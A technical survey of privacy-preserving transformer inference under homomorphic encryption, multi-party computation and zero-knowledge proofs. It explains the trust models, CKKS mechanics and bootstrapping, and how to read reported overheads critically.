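# The cost of running large neural networks under homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proof

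## What the three kinds of cryptography protect, and what a transformer asks of them

Fully homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs can protect the use of a neural network on somebody else's computers. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation keep the user's data from whoever runs the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated model produced a given answer, without revealing anything else. The ideas are decades old, but their use on large language models is recent. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) traces multi-party computation to Andrew Yao's work in the early 1980s and the first fully homomorphic scheme to Craig Gentry in 2009. All three techniques make a model much slower and more expensive to run.

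A hospital may want a cloud-hosted language model to summarise a patient's record, but the provider must not read the record. Because a clinician will act on the summary, the hospital also wants to know which model wrote it. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) motivate their tutorial, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, with a nearly identical case, and they mention two ways to avoid the cryptography. The hospital can run the model itself, if it can get the weights and owns the hardware, or it can use a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a computation and attests to which code ran.

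Customers have some reason to want to check which model a provider is running. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers, in which 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models had different output distributions from the weights Meta released. This does not necessarily indicate fraud, because compressing the weights to save memory can also shift the outputs. A customer who sees only single answers cannot tell whether the distribution has changed.

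### Who holds what, and who learns what

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The hospital generates a secret key and keeps it. It encrypts the record and sends the ciphertext with public evaluation keys, which let the server multiply and rearrange ciphertexts without decrypting them. The server keeps its model weights unencrypted, applies the model to the ciphertext and returns an encrypted result that only the hospital can decrypt. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes this property as Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x) + ε. The small error ε arises because CKKS, the scheme most used for neural networks, computes approximately on long vectors of real numbers.

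In the system that Fan, Chen and colleagues describe in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (2026), the client splits the prompt into tokens, turns them into vectors, encrypts them, and does nothing more until the result arrives. Secrecy rests on mathematics alone, so the user need not trust the server's hardware or software, or assume that no one colludes (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, *Cerium*, 2025). The server still learns the size of the input, the number of tokens generated and which model the user queried.

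FHE does not guarantee that the server did the right computation. A provider could run a smaller model over the ciphertext, and the hospital would still decrypt a fluent summary. *HE-OFT* (2026) proves a stronger result for several clients fine-tuning a model together. A client cannot tell from a ciphertext whether it contains the agreed output or something the server substituted, so no protocol in which clients decrypt whatever the server presents can be secure against a server that cheats.

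Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's data. Most MPC protocols for neural networks use secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal it only when combined. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 100 and the secret is 7. One party gets a random number, say 62, and the other gets 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Either share alone is uniformly random. The parties can add two shared numbers, or multiply one by a constant they both know, by doing the same operation on their own shares without sending anything.

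To multiply two secrets x and y, the parties have to communicate. They usually use a Beaver triple, as in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026). The triple consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab. The parties reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other, which reveals nothing about x or y because a and b are random and used only once. They then compute shares of c + db + ea + de, which equals xy. For example, if x = 7, y = 5, a = 3 and b = 9, then d = 4 and e = −4, and the sum is 27 + 36 − 12 − 16 = 35. The triples come from preprocessing, which is the computation and data transfer done before the input is known.

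MPC protocols differ in who the parties are. In *EncFormer*, which mixes FHE with MPC, they are the client and the server, so the hospital's machine must take part from the first layer to the last. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses two servers instead, so the client can send each one a share of its input and then disconnect. A dealer supplies the preprocessing material. Security holds as long as at most one server is corrupt. If the operators of the two servers pool their shares, they can recover the record with one addition per number, and the hospital would never find out. The hospital must therefore rely on contracts and audits for assurance that the operators are independent.

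A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a given output. It is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, it runs the model and then proves that the committed weights produce this output from this input. The client checks the proof against the published commitment. *zkComposer* (2026) points out that without such a proof, clients could check an answer only if the provider gave them its weights so they could rerun the model.

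*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the standard definitions to a committed language model. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted, so it cannot swap the weights or alter the architecture. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the weights or the values inside the network beyond the truth of the statement. These properties do not hide the record from the provider, and *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) states that the provider sees the prompt in the clear, as in any ordinary cloud service. A valid proof shows that a particular set of weights produced the answer, but not that the summary is accurate.

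| | Who holds what | What it guarantees | What it does not guarantee | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | Client: secret key. Server: weights and ciphertexts | The server cannot read the prompt or the answer | That the agreed model ran | The encryption scheme for secrecy, the server for a correct answer |
| MPC | Each party: one share of every secret value | No party sees another's input | Secrecy if the parties collude; that the server supplied the agreed weights | Servers that do not collude, or no outsider if the client takes part throughout |
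| Proof of inference | Provider: prompt and weights. Client: commitment and proof | The committed model produced this output | Secrecy of the prompt from the provider | That the commitment belongs to the advertised model |

The hospital needs a separate mechanism for each of the two things it wants. It could ask for FHE plus a proof that the server evaluated the right function on the ciphertexts, which is one of the remedies *HE-OFT* names. The proof must then cover the encrypted computation, which is far larger than the inference itself. The hospital also needs the provider to cooperate. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences, and the customer could adopt none of the cryptographic ones alone.

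### Semi-honest and malicious parties

The strength of these guarantees depends on how the parties might behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, while a malicious party may break its rules. Cryptographers define security against either kind by comparing the protocol with an imaginary world in which everyone gives their inputs to a trusted party, who returns only the results. Evans and colleagues consider a protocol secure if an attacker can achieve nothing in reality that a corresponding attacker could not achieve in that world.

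*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems and reports that most assume semi-honest parties. This assumes the answer to half of the hospital's question, since a provider assumed to follow the protocol is also assumed to run the right model. Still, the assumption is plausible for some parties. Evans and colleagues give the example of a participant whom the others trust to act honestly, but who cannot guarantee that nobody will break into its storage later. Many cloud providers fit that description.

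Security against malicious parties does not ensure that the server uses the right weights. The definition holds a corrupt party to the agreed function but lets it choose its own input, and in private inference the weights are the server's input. A maliciously secure protocol will therefore compute a summary correctly from whatever weights the server supplies, and the hospital still needs a way to bind the server to the right ones. Proofs of inference include that binding, and soundness is by definition a guarantee against provers who cheat.

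### Hiding the input and hiding the weights

The provider also has a secret to protect, the model's weights. Das and colleagues distinguish input privacy, which hides the prompt from the server, from model privacy, which hides the weights from the client, and call the combination mutual privacy. Published systems differ in how they handle the weights. Fan and colleagues treat them as public and protect only the prompt. Jayashankar and colleagues leave model stealing out of scope, because the client receives the model's outputs and can try to learn from them. *FHEON* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server holds the weights in plaintext, and mentions that they could also be encrypted, which would matter to a model owner who rents someone else's machines.

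Weights may not be safe even if they never leave the server. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) sends the steps that are hard to compute under encryption back to the client, which computes them in plaintext and therefore sees intermediate values from the model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) acknowledges that such observations divide the network into shallow segments, each of which a determined client can recover with a regression that takes little compute, although the patient's data stay protected.

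### One transformer layer

A transformer is a stack of near-identical layers. Several encrypted systems use Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, as their test case. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, and each token enters a layer as a vector of 4,096 numbers and leaves as a vector of the same length.

The layer begins with normalisation. Llama divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which takes one inverse square root per token; older models such as BERT subtract the mean first. Three weight matrices then project the vector to a query, a key and a value. Llama 3 8B splits the query into 32 heads of 128 numbers each, and every four query heads share one key head and one value head, so there are eight of each. The layer then rotates the queries and keys by publicly known angles that depend on the token's position.

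Attention comes next. In each head, the layer takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one, and divides by √128. The results are the attention scores, written QKᵀ/√d for the whole prompt. Softmax turns a row of scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that sum to one by replacing each sᵢ with exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). The layer uses these weights to average the values, passes the result through an output projection, and adds it to the input vector.

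After a second normalisation, the feed-forward block uses two different matrices to expand each vector of 4,096 numbers into two vectors of 14,336. It applies the activation function SiLU, x / (1 + exp(−x)), to one of them, multiplies the two entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to reduce the product to 4,096 numbers. BERT and GPT-2 expand each vector only once and use a similar activation function, GELU. Softmax, normalisation and the activation function are the nonlinear steps, and everything else consists of additions and multiplications.

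When the prompt is encrypted but the weights are not, applying the seven weight matrices of a Llama layer multiplies secret numbers by known ones. Computing the attention scores and averaging the values require multiplying secret numbers together, which takes more computation in FHE and a Beaver triple in MPC. If the weights are also secret, every multiplication in the layer is between secret numbers.

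### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

A language model processes a request in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, here the patient's record. Decode produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next. Because later tokens attend to earlier ones, the server stores the keys and values of all tokens so far in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the cache's size as 2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes, for L layers, H key-value heads of D numbers each, S tokens and b bytes per number. For Llama 3 8B at two bytes per number, that is 128 KiB per token and half a gibibyte for a record of 4,096 tokens.

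The two phases use hardware differently even without cryptography. Prefill is a series of large matrix products that keep the arithmetic units busy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that memory speed limits decode because the processor must fetch each weight matrix from memory again for every token.

Under protection, the cache must consist of ciphertexts or shares. Decode also requires choosing a token after each pass through the layers. The model outputs a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and either the hospital or the server must choose a token from those scores and look up its vector. If the hospital does this, it has to decrypt, choose and encrypt again for every token of the summary, so an FHE client can go offline only within a single pass. If the server does it, both the choice and the lookup must happen under encryption,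 which Lim and colleagues count among the unsolved parts of a complete system.

### Why the cheap steps become the dear ones

Matrix products account for nearly all the operations in ordinary inference. For one token in one layer of Llama 3 8B, the weight matrices take about 218 million multiplications, and attention adds about 8 million when the context holds 1,000 tokens. The nonlinear steps are 14,336 evaluations of SiLU, 32,000 exponentials, 32 divisions and two inverse square roots, or roughly one nonlinear evaluation for every 4,900 multiplications. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) reports a similar split for GPT-2 at a length of 8,192 tokens, with 99.43% of operations in matrix products and 0.56% in softmax. Even on a normal chip, exponentials take more time than their number suggests. An Nvidia H100 can do 256 multiply-accumulate operations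 in matrix products for each exponential.

Cryptography greatly widens that disparity, because it offers addition and multiplication but no efficient comparison, division or exponential. Under CKKS, the server has to approximate these functions with polynomials. Lim and colleagues describe a common approximation of the exponential, exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ), with k equal to 7 or 8, which takes seven or eight squarings in sequence. For a reciprocal 1/a, the server can start from a guess z and repeatedly replace it with z(2 − az). Each replacement takes two successive multiplications. Comparison is harder still, because its result jumps from 0 to 1 and polynomials approximate jumps poorly.

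Under homomorphic encryption, the main difficulty is the number of multiplications that must happen one after another. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of these before it needs bootstrapping, the slow step that refreshes it. The millions of multiplications in a matrix product run in parallel and can use as little as one level of that limit, while a single softmax uses many.

MPC's main overhead is instead the messages the parties exchange. Multiplying two secret-shared matrices takes one round of communication, whatever their size. To compare two shared numbers, the protocol in *Interflow* (2026) splits them into digits, compares the digits without either party seeing them, and combines the results from the most significant digit down. Softmax needs many exchanges in sequence to compute its exponentials and division, so on a slow network the parties spend much of their time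 waiting.

Division is easier to handle in proofs of inference because the prover already knows the answer. The prover supplies the quotient, and the proof shows that the quotient times the divisor gives the dividend. For exponentials and activation functions, Wang uses tables of 65,536 precomputed values and proves that each input-output pair appears in the table. The proof must also cover the matrix products, and even GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, needs more than 100 million multiplications for one pass.

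The most demanding nonlinear step depends on the technique. According to Das and colleagues, GELU requires the most communication under MPC but only a fairly shallow polynomial under FHE, where the inverse square root in normalisation requires the deepest. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 20 CKKS-based frameworks that have run language models from end to end, the largest with 8 billion parameters, although earlier surveys had concluded that FHE could not feasibly evaluate nonlinear functions. Matrix products also add work. When Fan and colleagues adapted an existing design for BERT to Llama 3 8B, the main bottleneck in the linear layers was the preparatory step of converting billions of plaintext weights into the polynomial form that CKKS can multiply.

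## How to read a reported overhead

Published times for protected inference range from a fraction of a second to hours. Much of that spread is because authors measure different things, and the shortest times are often not how long a user waits for an answer.

### What a benchmark can measure

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Wait for one answer | How long does a user with a single request wait for the complete result? |
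| Time to first token | How long does the user wait before the answer begins? |
| Time per later token | How fast does the answer continue after that? |
| Amortised time | How many inputs can the machine process in a day if every batch is full? |
| Bytes sent | How long will the transfer take on a given connection? |
| Rounds | How many times must the parties stop and wait for each other's messages? |
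| Preprocessing | How much work and data transfer comes before the input is known? |
| Key size | How much key material must someone send and store? |
| Memory | Which machines can run the system at all? |
| Money per token | What does the operator pay for each token of output? |

The total wait for a generated text is the time to first token plus the time per later token multiplied by the number of later tokens. If a paper reports only one of these times, readers can't calculate the wait. Das and colleagues list PUMA, a three-party system, at 164 seconds per token, but that is the time for the second token and excludes prefill.

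A reader who knows how many bytes a system sends and how many rounds of communication it needs can estimate how long it would take on a different network. BumbleBee, in which the client and the server compute together, sends 5.6 GB per token, so the transfer alone would take about seven and a half minutes on a 100 Mbit/s connection. Rounds add a delay that more bandwidth does not reduce. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a protocol with 1,000 rounds spends 50 seconds waiting.

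Preprocessing can take longer than everything counted in the headline figure. SIGMA, a system with two servers and a dealer, takes 23 to 38 seconds per pass for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, counting only the work after the input arrives. Das and colleagues put the key material for each query at 255 to 419 GB, which would take roughly four to six minutes to send over a 9.4 Gbit/s connection. Key transfer matters much less when the keys are reusable, as in FHE, where a client can upload its evaluation keys once and use them for many requests.

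The monetary cost per token depends on amortised time, because requests in the same batch split the cost of the machine. A system can therefore be fairly cheap per token and still keep each user waiting for hours.

### The baseline of an overhead ratio

The overhead ratio is the time or cost of a protected run divided by that of running the same model unprotected on stated hardware. The unprotected time also depends on the software. *The Framework Tax* (2023) gives times for BERT-base processing one input at a time: 6.14 milliseconds with one common software framework, 2.56 with another, and 2.11 with the second framework and a further optimisation. A protected run of 60 seconds would have an overhead ratio of about 9,800 against the slowest of these and 28,400 against the fastest.

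The baseline also depends on batching. In the slowest of those runs, only 18.5% of the GPU's compute units were active, so the GPU could have processed more inputs in the same time. Dividing a protected system's amortised time per input by the unprotected time for a single input therefore makes the overhead look smaller than it is. Both times should be measured on single inputs, or both on full batches.

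### An audit of 62 systems

In October 2026 Das and colleagues published their audit of how far the numbers in this literature can be compared. They first filled in a card for each of the 62 systems, which they call a Private Inference Contract card. It has five groups of fields:

- the model, its size and the type of task
- what the system protects, and against whom
- the cryptographic mechanism, and how closely the protected model follows the original
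- the measured costs, with the phases, batch and network they refer to
- the baseline, and any information the paper leaves out

They then put all 1,891 possible pairs of systems through eight tests. A pair passes them all if both systems protect the same things, assume the same attackers and parties, run the same type of model, stay equally faithful to it, count the same phases of work, treat batches alike, use a similar network and report enough to check all this. One explicit conflict makes the comparison invalid. If there is no conflict but some information is missing, a reader can describe the two results side by side but cannot rank them.

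Even BOLT and BumbleBee, which researchers often compare, pass only six of the eight checks for comparability. Both combine FHE with two-party MPC and run BERT-base. The other two checks cannot be resolved because BOLT does not state whether its cost is amortised, and BumbleBee reports rounds only for individual components.

Of the 1,891 pairs, 395 share a workload. Requiring equal fidelity to the original model reduces these to 277, and adding the gates for attackers, privacy and cost leaves 58. Only one pair, Euston and NEXUS, passes all eight gates, because one team reimplemented the other's system. Even these two papers differ on whether the total time includes work on the user's machine. Of the other 394 pairs that share a workload, 339 fail on an explicit conflict and 55 on missing information, so better reporting would not make most of them pass.

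Das and colleagues also examined where each paper's headline speed-up came from. Better protocols contributed in 49 of the 62 papers and were the main cause in 22, but they were never the only cause. Other changes included a lighter model, a larger batch, newer hardware or a narrower definition of overhead. The count of zero is partly due to a strict rule, which ruled out protocols as the only cause if anything else differed or if the baseline gave too little information to check. Even so, it is a good reason not to divide one published time by another and credit the result to cryptography.

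The data were extracted by hand, and a language model then reread every paper without seeing the entries. The two readings agreed 70% of the time across all factual fields, and 87 to 98% of the time on several that matter most to the gates, such as the type of attacker. Checking the disagreements led to corrections in 40 of 992 fields. Errors on that scale could affect individual pairs but would hardly change the overall finding.

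The most reliable way to compare a new system with an older one is to rerun the older one under the same conditions. Fan and colleagues reran THOR, an earlier FHE design, with the same model, input, encryption parameters and hardware as their own system. THOR took 1,651.9 seconds, and their system was 4.51 times as fast, or about 366 seconds. Both times exclude preparatory work, so they are still comparable.

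### The gap to unprotected inference

Al Badawi and colleagues make a similar complaint after surveying 20 CKKS frameworks, which differ in packing, fidelity, software, hardware and choice of metrics. They propose a Private LLM Card System, a standard form for reporting configurations and results in future papers. Das and colleagues instead reconstructed their cards from papers already published.

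Readers can also use a test from Al Badawi and colleagues, who call an implementation model-preserving if it runs a standard model, without retraining or substituted parts, and keeps the entire prompt encrypted. Only 20% of the implementations they surveyed meet both conditions. The condition on the prompt is easy to overlook. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) describes a system for Llama 2 7B that accepts up to 4,096 input tokens, but only the last 128 are encrypted. That may suit a short private question about a long public document, but a hospital would have to fit everything confidential into those 128 tokens.

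They estimate that encrypted inference is roughly four orders of magnitude slower than plaintext inference, so a computation that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take more than three minutes. They conclude that this gap keeps CKKS impractical for many applications in which a person is waiting. Their open-source reference system, POLARIS, so far supports only BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini, which are much smaller than BERT-base. Das and colleagues project a gap of three to five orders of magnitude for a 70-billion-parameter model under MPC and FHE.

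### Thirty seconds per input, or two hours

*Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) reports 29.98 seconds per input for BERT-base on one Nvidia A100 GPU. This is an amortised figure, the time for a full batch of 256 inputs divided by 256. The whole batch takes about two hours, and the first answer would be ready after 30 seconds only if the GPU processed the inputs one after another.

Terrazzo's encryption scheme prevents any input in a batch from finishing ahead of the others. Terrazzo uses the GL scheme, which multiplies encrypted matrices directly instead of building the product from operations on vectors. One GL ciphertext holds a stack of p − 1 matrices, where p is a prime, and each operation acts on the whole stack (Gentry and Lee, 2026, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic*). For p = 257 the stack has 256 matrices, which matches Terrazzo's batch. Terrazzo divides ciphertexts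 into slices that the GPU can schedule separately, but each slice contains a piece of every matrix in the stack.

All 256 answers should therefore arrive together, after 256 × 29.98 seconds, or about two hours and eight minutes. Shokri and Tsoutsos report 7.04 seconds per input on an RTX 5090, a consumer card, which by the same calculation gives half an hour. A user with only one document waits just as long, because the GPU also processes the empty places in the stack.

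Gentry and Lee's CPU timings show the same contrast on a small scale. Key switching, a maintenance step that follows many operations on ciphertexts, takes 1.169 seconds in a GL entry-by-entry multiplication, while a rotation in a conventional library takes 0.0034 seconds. The GL step takes nearly 350 times as long, but the amortised times (divided by the number of values in each ciphertext) are close, at 1.1 and 0.8 microseconds.

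Shokri and Tsoutsos claim that Terrazzo achieves speed-ups of 2.20 to 20.09 times over earlier systems on a single A100. The larger factor implies that the slowest of those systems needs about 602 seconds per input, which is roughly what THOR takes for one BERT-base input processed alone. If that system is THOR, the factor compares Terrazzo's average time per input in a batch with THOR's time for a single input. A hospital with one document would get its answer in ten minutes from THOR and in two hours from Terrazzo. With 256 documents, it would wait about 43 hours for THOR but still only two for Terrazzo, which becomes faster at 13 documents.

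Some amortised figures are per slice rather than per input. *Low-Depth Bootstrapping for Matrix-Native FHE* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026), a companion paper, compares bootstrapping times this way. CKKS takes 0.78 to 1.21 times as long as GL on one processor thread, and 1.05 to 1.95 times as long on 32. Which scheme is faster can therefore depend on the number of threads, and neither range gives the time for a complete inference.

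### Eighty tokens per second on a desktop processor

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference* (Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou, 2026) reports up to 80 tokens per second on an Intel i9 processor. The unprotected model produces 142 tokens per second on the same machine, so the overhead ratio would be below two. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate a ratio of about ten thousand.

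The explanation is in the description of the method. The faster of the two variants encrypts only one of the model's 1,024 attention heads, in the first of 32 layers. The client computes everything up to that point, encrypts the intermediate values and sends them to the server. The server evaluates the attention step and returns the result, which the client decrypts before running the rest of the model unencrypted. A client that can do this already has nearly the whole model and hardly needs the server. If the server ran the other 31 layers instead, it would see their intermediate values unencrypted.

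The slower variant covers all 32 layers and produces 30 tokens per second, but it replaces only attention modules. It leaves the feed-forward blocks unchanged, and these account for about four-fifths of the weight multiplications in a Llama 3 8B layer.

The timings may also include little encrypted computation. Abdennebi and colleagues' software library has a "simulate" mode, which predicts accuracy using unencrypted data, and an "execute" mode, which is supposed to compute on encrypted data. In a typical test of the faster variant on the i9, simulation took 0.239 seconds and execution took 0.237. On an AMD server, this variant produced 35 to 37 tokens per second, while the plain model produced 22 to 24. Abdennebi and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the processor's cache. But encrypting an attention head can only add work, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.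 The 80 tokens per second is best read as the speed of an almost entirely unencrypted Llama 3.

The reported accuracy of 98% is for k = 500, and the paper describes k both as the number of new tokens and as a breadth of candidate tokens. The running time is about 0.24 seconds whether k is 1 or 500. Generating 500 tokens in that time would mean about 2,100 per second, far above the speed the paper reports, so k is more plausibly the number of top candidates that count as a match. At k = 1 the accuracy is 47.2%.

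### A checklist for any paper

- Which layers, and which tokens of the prompt, did the authors encrypt? Who can see the rest?
- Did they run the standard model, or did they retrain it, shrink it or replace parts of it?
- Which parties must follow the protocol, and which must not collude?
- Is the time for one input or for a share of a batch? If all the answers arrive together, multiply it by the batch size.
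- Does it cover the whole answer, the first token or a later one?
- Does it include preprocessing, the transfer of keys and the client's own work?
- How many bytes and rounds does the system need, and what would they cost on the network it will actually use?
- Does the baseline use the same model, hardware and batch size, and did the authors run it themselves?
- Did the machine carry out the encrypted computation from start to finish, or did the authors simulate part of it or add up separate measurements?

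## How a transformer runs under homomorphic encryption

CKKS lets a server add encrypted vectors, multiply them entry by entry, and shift the entries of a vector cyclically. Every step of a transformer has to be built from these three operations. Key switching and bootstrapping keep the ciphertexts usable, and they often take longer than the model's own arithmetic.

### Slots, noise and scale

A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, and how many numbers it can hold depends on the number of coefficients in each polynomial, called the ring degree N. Systems for language models mostly use N = 65,536, which usually gives N/2 = 32,768 slots, each holding one number. To encode a vector, the client multiplies each number by a large scale factor Δ, often around 2⁴⁰, then applies an inverse Fourier transform and rounds the results to get a polynomial m with integer coefficients. Multiplying two such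 polynomials multiplies their vectors slot by slot.

To encrypt m, the client picks a random polynomial a and a small random error e. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b) with b = −a·s + m + e, where s is the secret key and all coefficients are reduced modulo a large integer Q. Whoever holds s can compute b + a·s = m + e. Without the error, an attacker who knew a few of the messages could solve for s with linear algebra. The scale is large enough that the error affects only the last digits of each number, as rounding would.

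A larger Δ gives more precision but uses up the modulus Q faster. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* simulated how much error Llama tolerates. At a precision of 2⁻¹², perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was the same as without encryption. At 2⁻⁹, it rose from 6.13 to 6.33 for Llama 3 8B.

### Multiplication and levels

Multiplying two numbers also multiplies their scales. Suppose the scale Δ is 1,000, so 1.5 becomes 1,500 and 2.25 becomes 2,250. Their product, 3,375,000, represents 3.375 at a scale of one million. Rescaling divides it by Δ, which gives 3,375 at the original scale.

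In CKKS, rescaling also divides the modulus by about Δ. A ciphertext's level is the number of successive multiplications that its remaining modulus allows. Security limits how large a modulus Q the client can start with for a given ring degree. Doubling the ring degree raises this limit but makes every polynomial twice as long.

### Rotation and key switching

The server can add two numbers only if they are in the same slot, so it has to rotate a vector to add up its entries. If a vector's eight entries fill all the slots, the server rotates the vector by four places and adds the result to the original. It then rotates that sum by two places and adds the rotated copy to it, and repeats this step on the new sum with a rotation of one place. Every slot then contains the total.

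Rotating a ciphertext leaves it encrypted under a rearranged version of the secret key s, and multiplying two ciphertexts leaves a term that needs s² to decrypt. In both cases the server performs a key switch, using an evaluation key from the client to convert the result back into a ciphertext under s. Multiplying a ciphertext by a known vector, such as model weights, needs no key switch.

Key switching is slow partly because Q has well over a thousand bits. Software libraries build Q as a product of small primes and store each coefficient as its remainders modulo those primes, so each polynomial becomes several, one per prime. Multiplying two of these polynomials term by term would take 4.3 billion products. The number-theoretic transform, a Fourier transform in modular arithmetic, reduces that to one product per coefficient, but each transform takes about 520,000 small steps. For each key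 switch, the server undoes the transform, extends the ciphertext to additional primes, transforms it again, multiplies it by the key and converts it back to the original primes.

Ciphertexts and keys are both large. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard bootstrapping benchmark with ring degree 65,536, 47 primes in Q and 12 more for key switching. The primes average just under 30 bits, so each remainder fits in a 4-byte word. A full-size ciphertext takes 2 polynomials × 65,536 coefficients × 47 primes × 4 bytes, or about 25 MB. It holds 32,768 numbers, so each takes roughly 750 bytes, compared with two bytes in ordinary inference. The evaluation key for one rotation distance has four pairs of polynomials over all 59 primes and takes about 124 MB. The server needs a different key for each distance it rotates by directly, and must read that key from memory for each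 rotation.

Memory speed can matter more than arithmetic. You et al. ran BERT-base on two Nvidia GPUs, an H100 and an RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 has about three times the H100's integer throughput but about half its memory bandwidth, and the H100 finished in 16% less time. Using profiling, they attributed most of the difference to steps that read large keys and encoded constants.

### Bootstrapping

When a ciphertext reaches level 0, the equation b + a·s = m + e holds only modulo a small remaining modulus q₀. To bootstrap the ciphertext, the server first treats the same pair as a ciphertext modulo the large Q. Decrypting it would then give m + e plus an unknown multiple of q₀ in each coefficient. The server has to remove those multiples without decrypting the ciphertext.

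The server approximately recovers m by moving the coefficients into slots and applying a polynomial that approximates a sine wave with period q₀. Adding a multiple of q₀ doesn't change the value of the sine, and near zero a sine is almost a straight line, so with suitable scaling the result is close to m. The server then moves the values back into the coefficients. The inputs must lie between −1 and 1, or precision drops quickly.

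This procedure itself uses levels because it consists of multiplications. In the configuration used in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating text under CKKS, moving the coefficients takes four levels, evaluating the sine takes eight, and moving the coefficients back takes three. The procedure therefore uses 15 levels and leaves 13 for the model.

Yu and colleagues also timed each operation on an Nvidia A100 GPU:

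| Operation | Level 1 (ms) | Level 13 (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Add two ciphertexts | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Multiply a ciphertext by a known vector | 0.066 | 0.179 |
| Rotate a ciphertext | 0.164 | 0.608 |
| Multiply two ciphertexts | 0.223 | 0.817 |
| Bootstrap to this level | 51.3 | 125.6 |

One bootstrap to level 13 takes as long as about 206 rotations at that level. Every operation except bootstrapping is three to four times as fast at level 1 as at level 13, because the server has fewer primes to process. It is therefore faster to do large matrix products just before a bootstrap than just after one.

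### Multiplying an encrypted vector by a known matrix

Multiplying a matrix by a vector normally means taking one row at a time and adding up products, but sums within a ciphertext are expensive. The diagonal method avoids them by cutting the matrix into diagonals that wrap round at the edge. For a 4-by-4 weight matrix W and an encrypted vector x, the server pairs them like this:

| Known diagonal of W | Encrypted vector |
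|---|---|
| (w₀₀, w₁₁, w₂₂, w₃₃) | (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) |
| (w₀₁, w₁₂, w₂₃, w₃₀) | (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₀) |
| (w₀₂, w₁₃, w₂₀, w₃₁) | (x₂, x₃, x₀, x₁) |
| (w₀₃, w₁₀, w₂₁, w₃₂) | (x₃, x₀, x₁, x₂) |

It multiplies each pair entry by entry and adds the four results. The first slot then contains w₀₀x₀ + w₀₁x₁ + w₀₂x₂ + w₀₃x₃, which is the first entry of Wx, and the other slots contain the other entries. This takes three rotations, four multiplications by known vectors, and one level.

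The baby-step giant-step method uses fewer rotations by sharing them. The server rotates x by one place and uses x and this rotated copy for the top two rows of the table. It uses the same two vectors for the bottom two rows, but with diagonals shifted back two places in advance. It then rotates the sum of the bottom two products by two places to put every entry in the right slot. This takes two rotations instead of three, and for a matrix with 4,096 diagonals the method takes 126 instead of 4,095.

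During decode, Llama 3 8B processes one vector of 4,096 numbers, which fills an eighth of the ciphertext's 32,768 slots. Rotating the ciphertext then brings in zeros from the empty slots instead of wrapping the vector round. Each correction takes two rotations, two masks of zeros and ones, and an extra level.

Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by putting a zero after each entry of the vector. In their example, with eight slots and four numbers, the vector becomes (x₀, 0, x₁, 0, x₂, 0, x₃, 0). Adding a copy rotated by one place gives (x₀, x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂, x₃, x₃, x₀), so the even slots contain x and the odd slots contain x shifted by one. One multiplication then handles two diagonals. The server rotates by four places for the other two diagonals, adds the results, and rotates once more to add each odd slot to the even slot before it. This takes three rotations and one level, compared with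 six rotations and two levels for the direct approach. The odd slots end up with unwanted values, which the server masks out as part of a multiplication in the next step.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this layout needs 52 rotations, while padding the vector with zeros to fill the ciphertext needs 375. At level 4 on a CPU, this layout took 1.33 seconds and padding took 15.8 seconds.

### Products of two encrypted matrices

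In attention, both matrices in each product are encrypted, so the server can no longer cut one into diagonals and shift those in advance. It has to rearrange ciphertexts with rotations and masks, and each multiplication needs a key switch. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* builds on a method that takes three levels to multiply two encrypted square matrices, and reduces this to one level when one matrix is known.

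Fan and colleagues measured the difference when they adapted THOR's layout to one layer of Llama 3 8B with 128 tokens. Rotations took up 75% of the time spent on products of two encrypted matrices, but only 2% of the time spent on products with weights. Attention accounts for about half a percent of the multiplications at this length, but it took up 46% of the time spent on all matrix products, excluding weight preparation.

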